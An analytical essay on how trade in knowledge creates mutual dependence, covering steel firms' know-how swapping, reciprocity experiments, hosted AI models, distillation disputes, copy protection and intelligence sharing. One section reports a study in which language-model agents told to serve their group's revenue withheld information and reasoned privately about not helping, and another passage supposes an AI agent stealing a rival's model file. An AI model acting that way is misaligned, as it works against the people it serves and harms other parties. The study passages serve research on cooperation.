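A firm that keeps quiet while the other shares gains 4 today but loses 6 in every later exchange if the other then stops sharing. It will share as long as its discount factor is at least 0.4. If Δ*R* were 12, two firms would still earn 20 each by sharing, but they would earn 22 each by keeping quiet, so they would have no reason to trade. Both firms gain from trade only when *R* is larger than Δ*R*. They would not gain from trading the formula worth 10 a year to a sole owner and 4 to each of two competitors, since *R* is 4 and Δ*R* is 6.

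Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared know-how freely, but stopped when rivals were about to compete for an important government contract and resumed once it had been awarded. He argues that a competent firm can usually work out a solution for itself, so being the only firm to have it is worth little. Just before a contract, rivals don't have time to do this, so Δ*R* rises. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years from a rolling method that no other minimill had, when an ordinary product cost about $284 a ton to produce. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

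This explanation casts doubt on how much the firms depended on each other. They traded freely what they could have developed themselves, so after a break they would have needed only more time and engineering work. But small improvements can add up. *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader, 1990) reports that minimills cut the average time to melt a batch of steel by 70 per cent between 1975 and 1985 without any radical change in technology. A firm might have fallen well behind if all its contacts had cut it off at once, but after losing only one it could have called somebody else.

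### Who gets help

Schrader surveyed technical managers in the specialty steel and minimill industry and received 294 usable answers. In the year before the survey, 83 per cent had given technical information to a colleague at another steel firm. To compare the two kinds of decision, he asked half of the managers to describe the last time they had given information and the other half the last time they had refused.

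About 29 per cent of the transfers went to a firm that was probably a competitor. Managers were more likely to refuse when the caller was a competitor, when the information mattered to their own firm, or when the caller couldn't easily get it elsewhere. They were more likely to help callers who had considerable technical knowledge. In 73 per cent of the transfers, the manager expected helping to improve his chance of getting information back. Friendship had no significant effect on the decision, although it may have influenced whom people felt able to call.

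Managers also described a norm that limited resale. A firm that received information was not supposed to pass it on to a third firm but could say who had it, so the third firm would still go to the original source. News of uncooperative behaviour seemed to travel fast, so a manager who refused to return a favour risked several relationships at once.

Managers whose firms took part in this exchange rated their firm's economic success at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 for other managers. But the same managers reported both the trading and the success, and successful firms may have had more to offer.

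Rivals have exchanged information in similar ways in other places and periods. Thomas Allen and colleagues studied the most significant recent innovation at each of 102 Irish, Spanish and Mexican firms. About 23 per cent of the important information came from personal contact with apparent competitors. The economic historian Robert Allen found that ironmakers in England's Cleveland district published the designs and performance of their new furnaces between 1850 and 1875, while the industry was improving its fuel efficiency. He called this collective invention and found it puzzling, because newcomers could use the information without giving anything back. Von Hippel suspects that the ironmakers were really trading, and that they published only information that had lost its value or never had much. It would be hard to tell from the written record what they held back.

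### A laboratory test of reciprocity

Field studies can't easily separate a partner's ability to return a favour from their willingness to do so. Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019), in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, tested the two separately by having 100 university students play Stein's game for money. In each match, two students acted as fund managers who competed for investors and took turns having investment ideas. A player with a new idea could share it or conceal it. Concealing it ended the match, and players then moved on to a new partner.

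In each treatment, the researchers set each player's chance of having a next idea at either 50 or 90 per cent. Each idea was worth three quarters as much as the last, and players competed for three eighths of the market. With both players at 50 per cent, sharing only just broke even, since 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, or three eighths. The last column of the table gives the average number of rounds there would have been if nobody had concealed anything.

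| Chance of a next idea (first player / second player) | First players who shared the opening idea | Average rounds | Average if all had shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 89% | 5.6 | 10 |
| 50% / 90% | 81% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 90% / 50% | 63% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% / 50% | 59% | 1.4 | 2 |

As the model predicts, players shared more when their partner was more likely to have something to give back. The partner's ability mattered more than the player's own. But even when both players had a 90 per cent chance of having an idea to share, 46 per cent of matches ended because somebody concealed one, although both would have expected to earn more if they had always shared.

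Before each decision, players also estimated how likely their partner was to share the next idea. If a player's estimate was ten percentage points higher, the player was 5.6 points more likely to share. A ten-point rise in the partner's ability increased the likelihood of sharing by less, about 3.5 points. Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that reducing uncertainty about a competitor's intentions promotes the exchange of ideas more than reducing uncertainty about its ability.

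The evidence on ability is stronger than the evidence on intentions because the researchers set ability themselves, whereas players estimated each other's intentions. Players who planned to conceal ideas may have assumed that others would too. Behavior in earlier matches fits this explanation. Players who had concealed an idea in an earlier match were 26 points less likely to share the opening idea in a later one, whereas those whose earlier partner had concealed one were only 8 points less likely. Still, a partner's concealment did reduce sharing with later partners who had done nothing wrong.

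### Language models that withhold information

One might expect AI agents to share more readily than students who compete for money, at least when instructed to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this over 20 rounds with groups of ten agents, all running the same language model. Each group held 100 different pieces of information, and a public directory showed which agent held what. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Agents could request and send any number of pieces at no cost, and senders kept their own copies.

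The instructions told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group. An agent's revenue came only from the tasks it completed, so sending a piece did not change that revenue. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted as soon as it could completed about 204 tasks. To find out why the models did worse, the researchers also ran versions in which software made all the requests or sent all the replies. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the program's.

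| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software sends the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks, reaching 95 per cent when software sent the replies, but it reached only 15 per cent when it had to answer requests itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information although they gained nothing by doing so. The private reasoning of agents in the weaker groups supports this, as it contained explicit decisions not to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but was poor at asking for what it needed and completing tasks.

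The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the ordinary game, its agents sent nearly as many truthful replies as they received requests, but when software made the requests, its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent. The fall may reflect a change in behaviour caused by the automatic requests, and not only a reluctance to share. The study also found no link between a model's general ability and its group's output, but it tested only eight models, too few to rule one out.

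Models that had withheld information did much better when senders received a small bonus for each truthful reply. This is encouraging for exchange between rivals, because in Stein's model the sender also benefits from sharing, through the partner's next idea. But the experiment did not test that kind of exchange, because the agents were not rivals and produced no new information. As the existing pieces spread through the group, there was less and less to ask for. The experiment does show that an agent can't assume a partner will share just because it loses nothing by doing so. The models differed so much that knowing which one a partner runs would be valuable, and the students' behaviour suggests that one unhelpful partner could make an agent warier of the next.

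### When the partner is worth keeping

If B disappears, A keeps every idea B has already shared but loses the ideas B would have had next. B can't deliver those in advance, and A can't steal them, because nobody has had them yet. This makes the exchange of new ideas the strongest case for lasting reliance based on knowledge. A buyer needs the seller of a formula only until delivery, and a novice needs the expert only until the last lesson, but A needs B for as long as B can take A's ideas further than A can alone.

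For this to hold, the two must differ in ability. Stein assumes that a firm can never take the next step by itself. Suppose instead that A, if it kept quiet, had some chance of finding each next idea alone, and that no more ideas followed its first failure. A would then have all the ideas it found to itself. With the numbers of the first example, in which B's chance is 50 per cent, A would share only if its own chance of finding the next idea was below about 35 per cent. Two agents that run the same model and have seen the same data would probably be too alike. They might still have information to swap, like the ten agents with their 100 pieces, but that reliance would end once both had all of it.

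The ideas must also build on one another, or the agents must be able to check them quickly. In Stein's model, lies ruin an exchange of unrelated ideas because nobody notices them in time. Steel engineers could trade unrelated tips because, as von Hippel points out, an engineer who gets advice tries it immediately and learns whether it works. AI agents that exchange code could run it within seconds. They would find it harder to detect a lie about a research direction that takes months to pursue, so each agent would have to rely on its partner's need for an honest reply.

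Finally, A must be unable to copy whatever enables B to have ideas. If B is an AI agent, A could steal the file that contains its model, or use distillation to gain similar abilities, and then have the next idea without B. A's loss from a break would then fall from 86 towards zero, and A would have a reason to attack B to get the file.

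## Selling the use of knowledge without handing it over

An accountant who prepares a client's tax return every year sells the finished return and keeps the skill, so the client has to come back. The owner of a formula can do the same by applying it for customers without giving it to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers do this when they sell hosted access to their leading AI models. The model's file stays on computers the seller controls, and customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers.

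### Why the customer comes back

Suppose the results of applying the formula are worth 10 a year to a buyer, and the seller charges 5 a year for them. If the seller has no running costs, each side gains 5 a year, so at a discount factor of 0.9, ending the relationship would cost each of them 45. In the apprenticeship with half-price lessons, this loss fell to zero during the training. Here it is still 45 after ten years, because the buyer knows no more about the formula than at the start.

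The loss is smaller if the buyer has a good alternative. If a competing service gives results worth 9 for the same price, a break costs the buyer only 1 a year, or 9 in total. As in the apprenticeship, what the seller withholds is worth stealing. Taking the formula would leave the buyer 45 better off before the costs of the theft. If the buyer destroyed the seller's computers, it would lose the service, so hosted access discourages sabotage much more than it discourages theft.

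According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, three days after unveiling it, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. It also planned to release the model's weights, or parameters, by the end of the month. While only Moonshot could run K3, customers depended on the company. Once the weights were public, any organisation with enough processors could run the model or sell access to it.

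### Skill that nobody can write down

Human experts have rarely needed a locked computer to protect what they know, because much of their skill is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully put it into words. The staff of a new factory may have a written manual for a process and still need experienced engineers to get it running.

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of passing on know-how. He added up what companies spent to transfer a manufacturing technology to a plant in another country, including engineers' time, staff training, and the extra costs of production while the new plant was learning. In 26 projects, these costs averaged 19 per cent of total project costs and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. Companies that had transferred a technology before could do it again more cheaply, so tacit skill becomes easier to pass on with practice.

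Selling this help raises the hold-up problem again. A buyer that has already learned what it needs may refuse the final payment, and a seller that already has its money may send its worst engineers. *Licensing Tacit Knowledge* (Arora, 1995) showed that a seller can solve both problems by bundling the help with a patent licence it can withdraw.

Suppose the licence and the know-how together are worth 100 to the buyer, the know-how alone 40 and the licence alone 30. The buyer owes a final payment of 50 after the seller's engineers have finished teaching, and loses the licence if it doesn't pay. If the engineers have taught the know-how properly, losing the licence would cost the buyer 60, so it pays. If they have taught nothing, the licence is worth only 30, so the buyer doesn't pay. The seller therefore has a reason to teach well, as long as teaching costs it less than 50. The bundle works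 because each part makes the other more valuable. In a later study of technology contracts signed by Indian firms, Arora found a pattern consistent with this explanation.

The arrangement works only if a court will enforce the patent after the seller withdraws the licence. AI agents beyond the reach of courts would need something else that the seller could withdraw, such as access to a hosted program that makes the know-how more useful.

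Many companies avoid the problem by not selling know-how to outsiders. IESE, a Spanish business school, cites official figures showing that 75 per cent of American technology exports in 2003 were between parent companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Tax may explain part of this, since multinationals can use royalties to move profits between countries. But companies are also more likely to use wholly owned plants when a technology is hard to teach or write down. Know-how that is hard to pass on can therefore lead to common ownership as well as to lasting trade between independent parties.

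### When the expert is a file

A language model can't fully explain how it writes a good program either, so its skill is tacit in much the same sense. But the skill can be copied without an explanation, because a copy of the model's file and the agent's written notes has the same ability as soon as someone runs it. Copying therefore mostly removes the costs that Teece measured, which slowed the spread of human know-how.

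Because a model can be copied, selling hosted access to it is both more profitable and riskier than human consulting. An accountant can serve only so many clients, while a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. But a rival who hires away an accountant gets one person's labour, while one who steals a model's file can run as many copies as it has processors for. The accountant's former employer loses that labour, whereas the developer still has the model but has gained a competitor. An AI agent that wanted customers to keep needing it would therefore have to guard its model file very carefully.

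### How a service leaks through its answers

Even a perfectly guarded file doesn't stop the skill from spreading, because customers can learn from the answers. In distillation, a developer gives many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's code or weights, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can do the same with a competitor's hosted model by keeping the answers they buy and using them as training examples.

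Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in November 2024 that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, uses this case to show how a developer can reuse answers as data without going back to the provider. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

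According to the same investigation, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced processors, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model. Even a partial copy can greatly reduce the buyer's reliance on the seller. If the buyer of the 5-a-year service could train a student worth 4 a year to it after all costs, it would lose only 1 a year from a break, or 9 in total instead of 45, while the seller would still lose 45. If the student were worth more than 5 a year, the seller would have to cut its price to keep the customer.

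The Shanghai researchers warned of a different danger, that a developer that distils too much may never learn to innovate and may have to wait for others to make the next breakthrough. It would then return to the teacher each time a better model appeared, so distillation can replace a need for daily answers with a need for new models.

### What developers alleged in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing so, as ITPro's *What is AI distillation* recounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

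The table lists these and later allegations. Lawfare is the source for Google's figure, CyberScoop for Alibaba's, and the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* for the two from September.

| Accuser | Accused | Alleged volume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
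| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Google, by April 2026 | Not named | 100,000 queries in one attack |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million interactions in six weeks |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot | 16,000 requests in July |

The smallest figure is also the most uncertain. OpenAI said that the July requests were attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. It said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and was unsure whether one actor was behind all of them. It did not say how many of the more than 4,000 users had links to Moonshot.

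The American government has backed the companies. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since late 2024. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of training R1, the model that made it famous, on such material and of falsely claiming to have needed very little computing power.

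Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. Later that month, China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations, saying that they lacked evidence and legal backing and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The ministry repeated its charge of a double standard in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes it calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world.

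Some people outside China were also cautious about K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claims and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI made its accusation at the end of September.

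The Reuters investigation is the closest thing to an independent check. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that training on American models' outputs had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. This supports the general claim but not the companies' figures, which rest on their own account records. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

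All the figures in the table count requests. They don't measure how much ability the accused companies gained, and the accusers have a commercial interest in the answer, so we cannot conclude that hosted models have already lost their value to copying. The dispute does show that the seller's legal protection is weak. Caixin Global quotes a Chinese intellectual property specialist who says that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

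Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax needed Anthropic to keep improving its models but didn't need to stay on good terms with it, because MiniMax was using accounts in other names. A seller can threaten to cut off a customer only if it knows who the customer is. Anonymous access therefore weakens the commercial argument for peace even when the buyer badly needs the service.

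Sellers can respond by watching for suspicious use, sharing information with one another and changing the answers they give to suspected distillers, as the American agencies recommended. Changing answers risks harming honest customers whom the seller suspects by mistake. A seller can also give everyone less detail, but distillers can usually still learn from any answers that are useful enough to sell.

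### Programs that run only once

Hosted access requires the seller to run the program itself. Cryptographers have looked for ways to give the buyer the program and still limit how the buyer can use it. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum (2008) proposed the one-time program, which a buyer can run only once, on an input of its choice. Software alone can't do this, because the buyer could copy it before the first run. They add a simple hardware device that holds two secret keys. The buyer can read either key, and the device then destroys the other.

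A sale works as follows:

1. The seller scrambles the program into a form that runs only with the right keys.
2. For each bit of the input, the seller supplies a device holding one key for 0 and one for 1.
3. The buyer reads the keys that spell out its input.
4. Those keys unlock the calculation for that input, and the buyer gets the result.

A 20-bit input has about a million possible values, and the buyer has the keys for only one. If the devices work as intended and the encryption is sound, the buyer learns nothing about the program except what that one result reveals. The seller doesn't learn the input.

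The proof is sound, but the method needs far too much data to be practical for AI models. Each run needs new devices and a newly scrambled program. A model with 10 billion parameters does roughly 10 billion multiplications to produce one word. If scrambling each multiplication takes about 100 logical steps of 32 bytes each, as with common methods, one word needs about 32 terabytes of data. One-time programs are more realistic for small secrets, such as a key that can sign one contract. The devices must also resist a buyer who opens them to read both keys.

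A buyer with a hundred one-time programs can keep using them even if somebody destroys the seller, so it doesn't need the seller until most of them are gone. As with the tractor that wears out, the buyer becomes more dependent as its supply runs down, and it eventually has to come back for more. A novice near the end of an apprenticeship has almost nothing left to come back for.

### Quantum copy protection

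Quantum physics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state, which suggests another way to protect a program. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed storing a program in such a state, so that the buyer could run it as often as it liked but couldn't turn it into two working programs. This would make the program a rival good, which a buyer could resell only by giving up its own copy. The seller would then not have to compete with a growing number of holders.

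In 2021 Aaronson and four colleagues showed how to protect any program whose behaviour a buyer can't learn from its outputs. Their proof relies on an idealised black box that the buyer can use but not look inside. The same year, Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no scheme without such a box can protect every program of this kind. Andrea Coladangelo and colleagues protected some cryptographic functions without the box, but had to assume that other advanced tools were secure.

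More recent work has returned to programs that can be run only once. An earlier proof had shown that quantum states alone can't produce such programs when each input has a single fixed output. Aparna Gupte and colleagues (2025) found that this obstacle doesn't apply to programs whose outputs are random enough, at least in the idealised black-box setting. This might eventually matter for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. All these schemes would need quantum computers that can reliably store and process delicate states for long periods, which no present machine can do for a program of useful size.

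Aaronson's condition that buyers can't learn the program from its outputs also excludes much of what AI agents would want to sell. If a buyer can distill a skill by training a student model on the program's answers, neither copy protection nor hosted access will stop the buyer from copying the skill.

Copy protection also doesn't bring the buyer back, because a program that runs forever never needs replacing. Ananth and La Placa studied a weaker arrangement, secure leasing, in which the buyer returns the program and the seller can check that the buyer has kept no working copy. This would suit commercial peace better, because the buyer would need to renew the lease to keep using the program.

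### Running a model in sealed hardware

Sealed inference, which means running a model inside a trusted execution environment, is already practical. The seller can install the model on the buyer's computers or a cloud provider's, and the buyer can use it without being able to read its weights. If the program needs a new key from the seller at regular intervals to keep running, the buyer still has a reason to return.

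Sealed inference gives no mathematical guarantee like that of a one-time program, because sealed hardware can leak, especially to a buyer that has the machine in its own building. Hostile agents would rely on the hardware most during a war, when it would be least safe because the buyer would no longer have any legal reason not to try to break into it. The buyer also sees the model's answers, so it can still distil the model.

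### When the service learns from the buyer

Knowledge can also flow from the buyer to the seller. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, described this in a post on X on 12 July 2026, reported in PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*, with the full text in sn scratchpad's *The Reverse Information Paradox*. Nadella argues that while Arrow's seller risks giving away knowledge to sell it, the buyer of an AI service risks giving away knowledge to use the service. The buyer provides know-how as well as money, because the service works better the more it learns about the buyer's business. Nadella thinks customers' corrections are especially revealing because each one shows what an experienced person would have done.

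Nadella gives no measurements of how much services have learned in this way. He also has a commercial interest in the matter. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* points out that Microsoft helped build what he warns about, and the remedies he recommends include tools that a company like Microsoft could sell.

George (2026) argues in *Learning by Transacting* that customers can't tell what their disclosures are worth, because the disclosures become valuable only when the service combines them with those of many other customers. In George's model, a service that values what it learns from customers will sell its answers for less than they cost to produce. Free accounts are then a payment for information, and customers who pay extra for a service that stores nothing are giving up that payment.

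While the learning continues, it makes each side more dependent on the other. If the seller in the hosted example also gains 2 a year from what it learns, and lowers its price from 5 to 4, the buyer and seller each gain 6 a year. Each would then lose 54 from a break instead of 45.

But the buyer's know-how may be a fixed stock, such as a law firm's way of reviewing contracts. Once the service has learned it, the extra 2 a year is gone, and the service can offer the same skill to the firm's competitors. Even while it is still learning, the service loses little when one law firm leaves, as long as a hundred others are teaching it similar things. By the time it has finished learning, the firm may no longer be able to do the work itself. The firm would then depend heavily on the service, which would hardly depend on the firm, and Keohane and Nye would expect the service to use this as bargaining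 power.

If the service keeps the firm's methods confidential only while the firm remains a customer, its knowledge could also threaten the firm. The threat would give the firm a reason to stay but also a reason to destroy the service, as with Anton and Yao's inventor.

Nadella advises companies to keep their own records, build their own tests of quality and avoid tying their systems to one model. He suggests they ask whether they could still operate if they lost access to any one model they use. This is a practical test of vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense. A company that passed it would be safer from its supplier but would also lose less if the two broke off trade, so the advice weakens the mutual reliance that commercial peace needs.

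He also wants customers to have the right to train their own models on the answers they buy, in effect distillation with permission. If customers did this while services learned from their corrections, each side could end up with most of what the other knew at the start, and their reliance on each other would fade, as it does when an apprenticeship ends.

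## Information that goes out of date

If a stock trader's price feed stops, the trader still has every price already delivered, but those prices are of little use within minutes. A formula stays useful longer, though a better one may replace it. In both cases, a buyer that breaks with its supplier keeps the information it has but loses what the supplier would have sent next.

### From stock to stream

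A stock is information that a seller delivers once, and a stream is a continuing supply of new information. When information goes out of date, a stock becomes a stream, because a buyer that wants current information has to keep buying.

Some information expires. A satellite photograph of a military convoy is valuable while the convoy is on the road and nearly worthless two days later. A buyer of such photographs, like a buyer of grain, soon needs more, and has as much to lose from a break with the seller if nobody else can supply them.

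Other information keeps working, but newer versions are better. A program for designing batteries might be worth 10 a year today, while next year's version will be worth 12. If the buyer and seller stop trading, the buyer still gets 10 a year from the old program and loses only the extra 2, until it can get an equally good program elsewhere. Much of what AI agents can sell, including code and trained models, goes out of date in this way.

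In one respect, a stream of information ties a buyer more closely to its supplier than grain does. A buyer planning to attack its grain supplier can fill its barns first, but it can't stockpile next month's prices or next year's program. As with a rival's future ideas, it can at most hope to capture the source, such as a satellite.

### The cost of falling behind

It is easy to derive a rough measure of what a buyer loses by falling behind, though it is only an illustration. Suppose that each month brings an advance that adds *g* a month to the buyer's income from then on. After a break, the buyer can still get each advance in some other way, for instance through its own research, but *L* months late. For each advance, it therefore loses *g* a month for *L* months. If the monthly interest rate is *r*, the value of this loss when the advance appears is

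*g* × (1 − *e*^(−*rL*)) / *r*.

The buyer suffers the same loss on the next advance, and on every one after that. Treating advances as a steady flow and adding up their discounted losses means dividing by *r* again, so

cost of a break = *g* × (1 − *e*^(−*rL*)) / *r*².

When *rL* is small, this is close to *gL*/*r*. With *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and *r* = 0.01 (a yearly discount factor of about 0.9), the cost is about 392. After four months, the buyer's income is permanently 4 a month lower than it would have been. That loss would be worth 400 if it began immediately, but it takes four months to build up, which reduces the cost by about 8.

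If the buyer can copy each advance instantly, *L* is 0 and a break causes no loss, however fast progress is. If progress stops, *g* is 0 and there is again no loss, even if the buyer would have needed ten years to copy an advance. The formula leaves out the price. If the seller charges half of what the stream is worth and has no costs, each side would lose 196.

### How far open models trail closed ones

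AI models provide some evidence about *L*. Developers sell closed models only through hosted access, while anyone can download an open-weight model. A customer that lost access to the leading closed models could switch to the best open one, so its *L* is roughly the time open models take to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

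The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

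The lag is different for some abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

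The table shows the loss that a break would cause at each of these lags if *g* is 1 and *r* is 0.01. The last row uses a newer estimate for cyber tasks from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, based on GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Lag in months | Cost of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | 296 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 | 392 |
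| The same, with the stricter definition | 6 | 582 |
| AISI, cyber tasks, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | 582 to 952 |
| AISI, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 | 392 to 676 |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 582 to 676 |

The lag of open models behind closed ones shows no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly, while AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading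 American models.

These estimates give the lag in months, but none shows what an advance is worth to a particular buyer. If an agent uses a model to sort invoices, last spring's model may do this perfectly well, in which case the agent's *g* is close to 0. Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's long network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The savings would offset part of a cut-off customer's loss.

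On the other hand, a complete break could make *L* longer than the measured lag. Open developers have had access to closed models throughout, and some may have distilled them. Without that access, open models might fall further behind. Open developers could also stop publishing their weights. Then a buyer would keep the models it had already downloaded, but would have to train the next ones itself or find another supplier.

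For some information, *L* can be very short. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. An agent that sold early warnings of software flaws could therefore charge for them only until the fix was public, because any buyer with an open model could then work out the flaw from the fix.

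### How states trade secrets

Governments have traded information that goes out of date for decades, often without money. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, describes how the United States gives South Korea signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) in exchange for intelligence from human sources. The United States and South Vietnam divided the work in a similar way during the Vietnam War. *Intelligence Sharing for Counter-Insurgency* explains that people in the host country speak the local languages, know the terrain and deal with civilians regularly. Such access can take years to build, so *L* is long.

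The best-known arrangement is the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that has lasted more than 70 years. Its members divide intelligence gathering by region. Australia, for example, monitors communications in South and East Asia, and an Australian government study found that the United States relies on this work and does not duplicate it.

Walsh points out in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that partners who specialise gain more from sharing but lose more if it stops. If one state photographs a target from the air while its partner recruits spies there, each loses the other's information when sharing ends. Australia had this problem after the Second World War. It had concentrated on studying the patterns of Japanese radio traffic while the Americans broke codes, so when the Americans temporarily withdrew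 from the Pacific, it had little code-breaking capacity of its own.

Intelligence can also be resold, and governments try to prevent this with the third-party rule. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes a 1961 agreement between the United States and Britain under which neither may pass the other's secrets to a third country unless the supplier agrees first. The rule keeps the supplier as the only source, much like the steel engineers' norm against passing on another firm's know-how.

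The rule is hard to enforce because the sharing is secret. Walsh notes that a government can hardly accuse a partner publicly without revealing what it shared. The stronger state therefore often supervises the weaker one's intelligence service, pays for part of it or vets its staff, as the United States did with West Germany's service early in the Cold War. This is less encouraging for commercial peace, because it means trade alone did not make these partners trustworthy.

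Some leaks do less harm as the information ages, since a month-old report on troop movements is of little use to anyone. But even an old report can reveal how the supplier got it. An enemy that learns which telephone line is being tapped can stop using it, and the supplier then gets no more information from that line. Even so, Byman finds that in almost all the cases he examines, including Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of American secrets, the damage was short-lived and cooperation resumed. Partners that need each other's future reports have a reason to forgive a leak.

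Many of these relationships are uneven. Byman cites a 2017 report that the United States provided 90 per cent of the intelligence shared with Australia in the Five Eyes, and a 2016 study that South Korea got 85 per cent of its signals and satellite intelligence on North Korea from the United States. South Korea has responded by developing its own surveillance, even where this duplicates American work. In terms of the formula, it is spending money to shorten its *L*.

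### The American pause in sharing with Ukraine

On 5 March 2025, the Trump administration said it had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, apparently to push President Zelensky towards peace talks with Russia. It lifted the pause on 11 March, after Ukraine signalled that it was open to a 30-day ceasefire. Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* concludes that the episode showed how far a supplier can use intelligence as leverage.

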